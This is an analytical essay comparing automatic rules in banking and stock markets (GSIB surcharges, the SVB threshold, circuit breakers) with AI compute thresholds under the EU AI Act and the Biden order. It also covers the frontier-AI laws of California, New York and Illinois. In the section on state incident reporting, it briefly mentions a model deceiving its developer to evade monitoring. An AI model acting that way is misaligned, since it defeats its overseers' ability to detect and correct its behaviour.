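The Fed derived the coefficients in the second score from data for 2012 and 2013 and has not changed them since 2015. These scores therefore rise as inflation and economic growth increase the dollar amounts on banks' books, much as unindexed tax brackets catch more income every year. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined second scores rose by 18 percent, while their first scores fell by 3 percent because the world totals grew too.

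The Federal Reserve considers much of that 18 percent a measurement error. It argues that a bank that grows more slowly than the economy becomes less of a systemic threat, even as its score rises. It proposes dividing most of the coefficients by 1.2 and then adjusting them every year for average growth in nominal GDP, the economy's output at current prices. If nominal GDP grew by 5 percent a year, a bank that also grew by 5 percent would keep the same score.

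An index of this kind also removes some of the restraint. Bank balance sheets grew much faster than their earlier trend after 2020, when governments and central banks responded to the pandemic. The fixed coefficients made that growth more expensive. The first score barely changed because it measures each bank's share of a world total, which would stay the same if every bank doubled in size. A relative measure can restrain only banks that outgrow the others.

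The Fed also considered indexing to consumer prices, which usually rise more slowly than nominal GDP. Scores would then creep upward with real growth, as the US income tax does. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest banks, goes further the other way. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, it argues for adjusting the coefficients for all growth since the end of 2012, when nominal economic activity was a little over half its present level.

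The Fed would skip the index adjustment whenever the three-year average of GDP growth was negative. Adjusting for a fall in GDP would raise banks' scores, and with them the capital they need, during a recession. Banks might respond by lending less and deepen the slump. A designer who wants a rule to steady the economy therefore has to check whether its index would tighten or loosen the rule in a downturn.

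None of this is in force yet. The Fed is withdrawing a proposal it published in 2023, and it took comments on the new one until June 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected the surcharge rule to be final soon, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reports that the average surcharge would drop from 2.7 to 2.3 percent.

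The gap between US and international surcharges adds to the pressure to loosen the rule. Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six US banks face higher surcharges at home than under the standard of the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, and that the gap is the widest on record. But the Fed can't stop surcharges from rising with bank size on its own, because the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, requires standards for large banks to become stricter with size and risk. Only Congress can remove that requirement, although it has already shown that it is willing to change where the stricter standards begin.

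### The 2018 threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank originally applied its stricter standards to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. That threshold covered many regional banks that had little in common with the largest Wall Street banks, and they lobbied against it. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked Congress to raise it. SVB then had about $40 billion in assets and was growing fast.

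In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. It let the Fed apply stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in certain circumstances, so part of an automatic rule became discretionary. In 2019 the Fed used this discretion in its "tailoring" rule, which sorted large banks into four categories and set much lighter requirements for most banks just above $100 billion than for those in the top categories.

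SVB passed $50 billion in assets around 2017, and under the old law the stricter standards would have applied soon afterwards. Under the new law, it entered the lightest of the four categories only in 2021. It ended that year with more than $200 billion and never reached $250 billion. In its category, SVB did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals. It also never went through the Fed's stress test, which estimates a bank's losses in a severe recession; its first was due in 2024.

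The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, and many of these belonged to technology companies backed by venture capital. In March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

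The Fed's own review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, appeared that April. It blamed the bank's managers for failing to manage basic risks, and the Fed's supervisors for failing to see how vulnerable the bank was and to act forcefully on the problems they did find. When it collapsed, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The review also concluded that recent policy changes had made supervision less effective by lowering standards, adding complexity and encouraging supervisors to be less assertive, according to Banking Exchange's *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse*.

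The review estimated that SVB would have failed the full liquidity coverage ratio by about 9 percent in December 2022 and 17 percent in February 2023. The old rules still might not have saved it. If SVB had faced the requirement from 2018, it would probably have arranged its balance sheet differently, and it could still have made bad bets on interest rates. But it would have had to hold more assets that it could sell quickly, regardless of what its examiners thought.

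In September 2026 Bowman announced the initial findings of a new review by the consulting firm Starling. It found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay in acting to a culture in which examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly, and not to tailoring. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". Senators had already questioned Starling's independence in a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), citing the firm's ties to Randal Quarles, the architect of the 2019 rule.

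The new findings call for caution. The Fed has not released the full report, and the initial findings mainly reassess three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. They also address a narrower question than Barr's review did. Even if tailoring left supervisors free to act in 2022, it could still have removed a liquidity requirement that applied whether or not they acted. If Starling is right that examiners avoided difficult decisions, that strengthens the case for automatic requirements.

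SVB also shows that total assets are a weak measure of danger. The bank was below the main threshold, but its depositors were unusually likely to withdraw their money, and its failure caused enough alarm that the government protected even its uninsured deposits. A lower threshold would have covered SVB along with many safer banks. A measure of uninsured deposits would have been better targeted, but few people were asking for one before the bank failed.

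The Fed again wants to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. It is also developing a rule to index its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. Bowman argues, EconoTimes reports, that some of these thresholds are four decades old and increasingly burden small banks whose relative size and risk have not changed. Indexing keeps a rule's reach roughly constant, whereas the 2018 change multiplied the threshold by five in one step, far more than eight years of inflation or growth could justify.

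### Stock-market circuit breakers

A rule that takes two years to respond is little help in a crash. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6 percent. The following year, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which stop all trading after a large fall. A pause gives buyers time to appear, traders time to check rumours, and brokers time to collect money their customers owe.

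The first circuit breakers halted trading when the Dow fell by fixed thresholds of 250 and 400 points. In 1988, 250 points was a fall of about 12 percent. The exchanges later raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but share prices rose faster. On October 27, 1997, the Dow fell by 554 points, which was only 7.2 percent, and trading stopped for the day. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in 1998.

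The present levels date from 2013 and apply to the S&P 500, a broader index. A fall of 7 percent from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., because the market is about to close. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. The next morning the calculation starts again from the new closing price, so no restriction carries over.

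These levels had never triggered a halt before March 2020, when the spread of Covid-19 set off the 7 percent halt four times in eight trading days.

| Date in 2020 | Time of halt | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On March 16 the halt came one second after the market opened, faster than any committee could have acted. Prices finished below the 7 percent line on three of the four days, so the pauses did not reverse the falls, but the index never fell as far as 13 percent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen otherwise.

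### China's four-day experiment

China introduced its own circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day.

The index triggered both halts on the first day. It was down 5 percent shortly after 1 p.m., and within a few minutes of trading resuming it was down 7 percent. On January 7 it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening. After the pause, the loss reached 7 percent almost immediately, and the market had closed for the day by 10 a.m. That evening the securities regulator suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days.

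The thresholds were too low and too close together for the Chinese market. Chinese share prices swing more than American ones, and the index had fallen by more than 5 percent on several days the previous summer. The second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, compared with six in the United States. After the first halt, investors knew that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next day.

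### The magnet effect

The Chinese regulator blamed the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to act before a halt and so help to cause it. Suppose the US index is down 6 percent and a fund plans to sell shares later in the day. If it waits, a halt may stop it from selling, so it sells at once. Other funds reason the same way, and their combined sales push the index through 7 percent. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made this argument in a 1994 paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, which showed that a halt can increase price swings by making people trade earlier.

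*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, adds a mechanism based on debt. Optimistic investors often borrow to buy shares, and they need to be able to sell quickly if prices fall. They can't sell during a halt, so they reduce their holdings as one approaches, which leaves more pessimistic investors to set the price. In the model, prices become much more volatile near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper also found supporting evidence in market data. But in the model, a halt can still leave investors better off if much of the trading it prevents is irrational speculation.

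The evidence from real markets is mixed. In a 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share's price could move in a day, David Cho and colleagues found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit, which fits poorly with the view that the magnet effect is mainly a cause of panic selling. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in a 2007 study of the Spanish market, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction instead of a long halt. Marcelle Arak and Richard Cook reached a similar conclusion about US Treasury bond futures in 1997.

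The effect is hard to isolate because a price that has fallen 6 percent is usually falling for a reason, and might well have fallen 7 percent without any rule. China's crash had other possible causes, including weak economic news, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. The American halts of March 2020 are also a weak test, because three of them came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for a rush.

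The contrast between China and Spain suggests that the magnet effect is stronger when a halt lasts longer. Traders have much more reason to rush when the market may close until the next day than when they face a five-minute auction. The gap between thresholds probably matters too, since China's sharpest falls came after the first halt, when prices were already very close to the second threshold.

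AI capability can also rise suddenly, and a surcharge with a two-year delay would take effect too late. A halt could take effect in time, but a developer that expected one at a published level of capability might rush to finish its largest training run first. A longer halt would strengthen this incentive. Regulators could weaken the incentive by keeping the trigger secret or deciding case by case, but developers could then no longer plan around the rule, and case-by-case decisions would bring back the delays that automatic rules are meant to avoid.

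## The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known compute threshold now in force. A developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model takes on extra safety duties, because the law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. Like the asset line in US bank law, the threshold triggers these duties almost automatically, and they stay the same however much more compute the developer uses. The number dates from 2023 and has not changed, although the largest training runs have grown many times over.

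### From an estimate to a notification

A developer first has to work out whether its model is "general-purpose". The Act's loose definition covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion, under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. However, a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10^23.

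Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk. The count is cumulative and includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of other models that helped to produce this one.

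Developers can estimate the total in two ways. For many language models, the training compute *C* is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half their peak speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 23 days to reach the threshold.

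Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers allocate their chips before a large run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the run's compute by then. It accepts an error of up to 30 percent. A developer could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is slightly above the threshold, but it has to keep counting during training and notify the Commission if the total passes 10^25.

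No official has to decide anything up to this point. The developer calculates the model's training compute, much as a taxpayer fills in a return, and the result determines whether the extra duties apply.

### One large step

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. Above 10^25 FLOP, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

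| Training compute of a general-purpose language model | Duties |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | The same |
| 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | The same, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| 10^27 FLOP | The same as at 1.1 × 10^25 |

If the extra duties cost a fixed amount to meet, the cost per FLOP at 10^27 would be about a hundredth of the cost at 10^25. The average burden would fall as developers grew, whereas under a progressive tax it rises with income.

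In practice, the cost may rise somewhat with capability. The Commission expects safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, and a model that could help someone attack a power grid needs more testing and protection than one that could not. But the rule itself does not raise the cost with each additional FLOP, so any increase depends on what evaluators find and on how strictly the Commission judges the developer's response.

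A developer whose model meets the threshold has to notify the Commission but can continue training without its permission. The duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research before release. The Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when the model is essential to a service the company provides to others.

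### Ways out and ways in

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has risks that someone must manage. Evidence that the model is weaker than its compute suggests, such as poor benchmark scores, can help. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so a developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one whose model used 10^27.

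This right to rebut partly makes up for the fixed number. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", which the European Commission does not interpret as a fixed level. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could argue that the leading models were far more capable. The effect is similar to indexing the threshold, except that officials have to accept the argument for each model separately.

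The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which sets out the reasons for the threshold, lists criteria that include the model's size and training data, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and individuals use it. Designation lets the Commission cover a dangerous model that was trained with little compute, but only after someone has noticed the danger.

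A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again every six months after a refusal. Article 52 offers no such review for a model classified under the compute presumption. The developer therefore seems to keep its duties for a model that was among the most advanced at notification, even if much stronger models have since replaced it.

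The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers in the original law. Parliament and the member states can block a delegated act, but it doesn't need their approval. They can also rewrite the whole law. In July 2026 they used an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and law enforcement, until December 2027 or later. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the 10^25 threshold among the amendments, and the consolidated text of Article 51 from that month still has the old number.

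### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, evaluating models, requiring safeguards, recalling a model and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

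The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

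Enforcement is much less automatic than the threshold itself. A payroll office withholds tax without negotiating, but the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The AI Office also has to judge whether a developer's evaluations were good enough. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The number of models above the threshold therefore matters a great deal, because each one needs staff attention.

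### Is compute a good enough filter?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds*, arguing that compute is the best available initial filter, mainly because of three properties.

Training compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found that when developers train larger models on more data, the models' errors in predicting text fall in a fairly regular way, and performance on many other tasks tends to improve. A developer also knows how much compute a model will use before training starts, whereas capability tests need a trained model and user numbers come only after release. Outsiders can check the amount, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a cloud company that rents them out has its own records of how long they ran.

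Heim and Koessler add that compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities that could not afford the paperwork. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads only to notification and closer examination, the results of which determine the safeguards. The AI Act mostly follows this pattern, although its security and incident-reporting duties apply before anyone has examined the model.

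Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She considers the link between compute and risk highly uncertain and quickly changing. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. For example, Cohere's 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 outperformed the older BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters. Better data, fine-tuning and techniques applied after training can improve a model without adding much to its FLOP count. Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so regulators have little basis for choosing 10^25 over another threshold.

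Hooker would keep thresholds in some form. She recommends a moving threshold, for example one based on a percentile of the models released each year, and an index of risk that includes more than compute.

The two papers agree that compute is an imperfect proxy but disagree about how much that matters. If the threshold captures a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money and can ask for an exemption. If it misses a dangerous one, the Commission has to find that model by other means. Hooker presents strong evidence, mostly about the second kind of error, but none of the alternatives she discusses would give a regulator a comparable figure before training begins. There is a good case for keeping compute as an early warning, but little reason to assume that models below the threshold are safe.

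### More capability from the same compute

When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, very few models had reached it. Developers have since found several ways to make models more capable without using more training compute.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors reported in 2024 that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, training would be about 16 times as efficient after three years, so a developer in 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 with about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

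The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a strong model could be well below the threshold. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, this took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version with further training in step-by-step reasoning, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) as threats to the threshold.

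Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the parent. The student can acquire much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the computation. The Commission's guidelines count the computation the parent uses to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the parent.

Suppose the parent model has a trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It then generates a trillion tokens of training data for a student model. Generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the student's total. Training the student, which has 50 billion parameters, on those tokens and 9 trillion others adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is therefore 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, even though it benefited from a training run that used 12 times the threshold.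 If the parent's output were publicly available, the student's developer could also leave out the compute used to generate it.

Because the threshold ignores inference, developers can also improve a finished model without adding to its counted FLOP, by letting it reason for longer before answering or generate a hundred answers and choose the best. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from techniques applied after the main training run, including tool use and better prompting. Most of these techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A developer could therefore release a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that performed as well in use as one well above the threshold.

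Companies that modify someone else's model can use even more compute before these duties apply. The Commission normally treats such a company as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 10^27 FLOP, another company could use 3 × 10^26 to modify it, 30 times the threshold for a new model, and remain under that limit. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It also expects few companies to reach the limit for now. But the limit rises as companies release larger models.

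### More models above the same line

Although dangerous models can now stay below the threshold, a growing number of unremarkable ones are above it. To see why, suppose that the largest training run of 2023 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the usual estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, and that the compute used in the largest run has quadrupled each year since. Suppose also that developers release ten new models a year in each tenfold range of compute below the largest run.

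| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models above a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 2024 | 8 × 10^25 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 2025 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| 2027 | 5.1 × 10^27 | 27 | 17 | 10 |
| 2028 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 33 | 23 | 10 |
| Total | | 108 | 56 | 60 |

The threshold is subject to bracket creep, at a faster rate than in any tax system. It was half the size of the largest training run in 2023 and is less than 1 percent of the largest in 2026. Each year, six more new models exceed it than the year before, even though developers are releasing no more models at any given distance from the frontier.

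The research group Epoch AI, which tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives the same Epoch count for May 2026, but the report is second-hand and Tech Jacks Solutions rates its evidence as weak. The real figure was probably well above 30 by then. Many developers no longer disclose their training compute, so outside counts probably miss some models. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

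Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how much computing power would be available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They expect, with 90 percent confidence, between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Their middle estimates are probably too low, because their database includes only notable models.

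If the Commission's evaluation unit still had 36 staff at the end of 2028, there would be about three to eight models per person. Some of those models would be obsolete or unavailable in Europe, and others would be minor variants. But the unit would still have less time for the few models most likely to cause serious harm.

### Raising, indexing or redefining the number

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, say to 10^26 FLOP. Developers would know exactly whether it applied to them, and the Commission could make the change by delegated act. But if training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase delays the problem by only about twenty months. After that, the new threshold would cover as many new models a year as the old one did before the change.

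Raising the threshold also takes a new decision each time, and the EU has been slow to make the first one. By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission planned to brief governments that September. In February 2026, it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April it had not committed to a change, and enforcement began in August with the original threshold. The largest training runs could have grown fourfold during that year.

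Indexing would avoid these repeated negotiations, but the result depends entirely on the index. If the threshold had risen fourfold a year since 2023, in line with training compute, it would have reached 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP after three years. If it had instead followed algorithmic progress, to keep covering models of the same capability, it would have fallen to 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth as high. The higher threshold would keep the Commission's workload manageable but exempt many models that seemed alarming in 2023. The lower one would cover those models, along with a very large number of others that hobbyists and small companies can download and run.

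An index written into law as a fixed growth rate could also fail badly. If the threshold started at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run and quadrupled each year while the largest run only doubled, it would overtake the largest run in a little over three years and cover no training runs. An index based on recent measurements would avoid this, though the Commission would need reliable data on training runs.

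The third remedy is to define the threshold relative to the largest model, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In the table, this rule covers ten new models every year. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The Commission is also well placed to apply it, because developers above 10^25 FLOP already have to report their training compute to two significant figures.

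But developers couldn't be sure in advance whether the rule would cover them. A company might plan a run expecting it to be above the threshold, but a rival could then train a much larger model and raise the threshold above the company's run. The Commission could limit this problem by announcing a figure once a year and applying it to all runs that began the following year. It would then have to decide how much to disclose, since the threshold would reveal the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret.

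A relative threshold suits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to the most advanced models of the day. But it would be a poor brake, for the same reason that the international score for bank surcharges barely responded when every bank grew together. If all developers used ten times as much compute, the same number would be above the threshold, with the same duties. A model that could help someone build a weapon would fall below the threshold once larger models appeared, though it would be just as dangerous.

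A relative threshold therefore works best for deciding which new models the Commission should examine first. Duties that respond to a specific danger need a separate trigger that does not move with the frontier, such as a measured capability. The Commission's power to designate individual models could serve part of this purpose, but only if its staff find the dangerous models among the many that are now cheap enough to train below the threshold.

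## American law: state thresholds and federal case-by-case decisions

The United States uses both automatic rules and discretionary decisions to govern AI. Three states have enacted compute thresholds similar to the EU's. The federal government had one too, but it now intervenes model by model.

### A reporting duty that ended with one signature

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the federal government about training runs they had begun or planned, how they protected the model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

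The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster that size would have roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and, at full speed, would take less than 12 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Like the EU's notification duty, this one applied without an official having to decide anything. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace the initial thresholds with its own and update them regularly. It proposed a system of quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it by January 20, 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order.

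Few if any released models had passed 10^26 FLOP by then, so the duty ended just as the models it was written for were arriving. Biden's rule worked automatically, but it was part of an executive order, which the next president can withdraw without asking Congress. Repealing a tax takes a vote in both houses.

### Two thresholds in three states

California, New York and Illinois have all adopted the 10^26 figure. California's *SB 53* (2025) calls any general-purpose model above it a "frontier model" and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" with further duties.

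New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same two thresholds. So does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Much of the text is identical in all three.

Every frontier developer must publish a short notice with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the acts define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

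A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if one has them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each release. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

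The acts differ mainly in how they enforce these duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

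Illinois is the first state to require an audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer and its auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements and followed its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

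Incident reports to a state mostly cover harm that has already happened. The theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

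### Where the ladder stops

Together the two thresholds make a short ladder. The five companies below are hypothetical.

| Revenue last year | Compute used for largest model | Duties under the three acts |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | None |
| $100 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Release notices, incident reports, no false statements |
| None | 10^28 FLOP | The same |
| $600 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | The same, plus framework, risk summaries, registration and audit |
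| $50 billion | 10^28 FLOP | The same as at $600 million |

The third company could be a start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors and sells nothing. It used 50 times as much compute to train its model as the fourth company did, but it has fewer duties. It also can't be fined for neglecting most of them, because the main penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers.

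California's legislators knew that revenue is a poor measure of danger. SB 53's stated aim is to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But the act also states that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, which may then require another law.

New York originally planned to measure compute at both steps. The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban.

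Above $500 million in revenue, a fixed fine shrinks relative to the size of the company. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.002 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for the larger company. That is 500 times the maximum fine in New York or Illinois for a repeated violation.

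New York and Illinois divide the cost of running their programmes among large developers in "pro rata" shares. If the shares were based on revenue or compute, they would be a small charge that rises with that measure, but neither act specifies what they are proportional to. The total can't rise much above what the two state offices spend.

Under the revenue test, a company whose revenue drops below $500 million loses its extra duties the following year. A company that meets the compute test continues to meet it, at least in California and New York, because both states define a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

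None of the three acts requires a developer to get approval for a larger training run or to delay a release because of what a model can do. The closest thing to a brake is the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. A company that has promised to withhold a model above a certain danger level can be fined for breaking that promise. But it can change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

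### Who can change the thresholds

Like the EU's threshold, the 10^26 threshold has fallen relative to the largest training runs. On the same assumptions about growth, it was five times the largest run when Biden signed his order and is about a thirteenth of the largest run in 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, analysts project about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

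This matters less than in Europe because the heaviest duties fall on companies rather than models. A large developer needs one framework and one Illinois audit a year, however many models it trains. The revenue test also keeps the number of large developers down, even as more companies can afford 10^26 FLOP.

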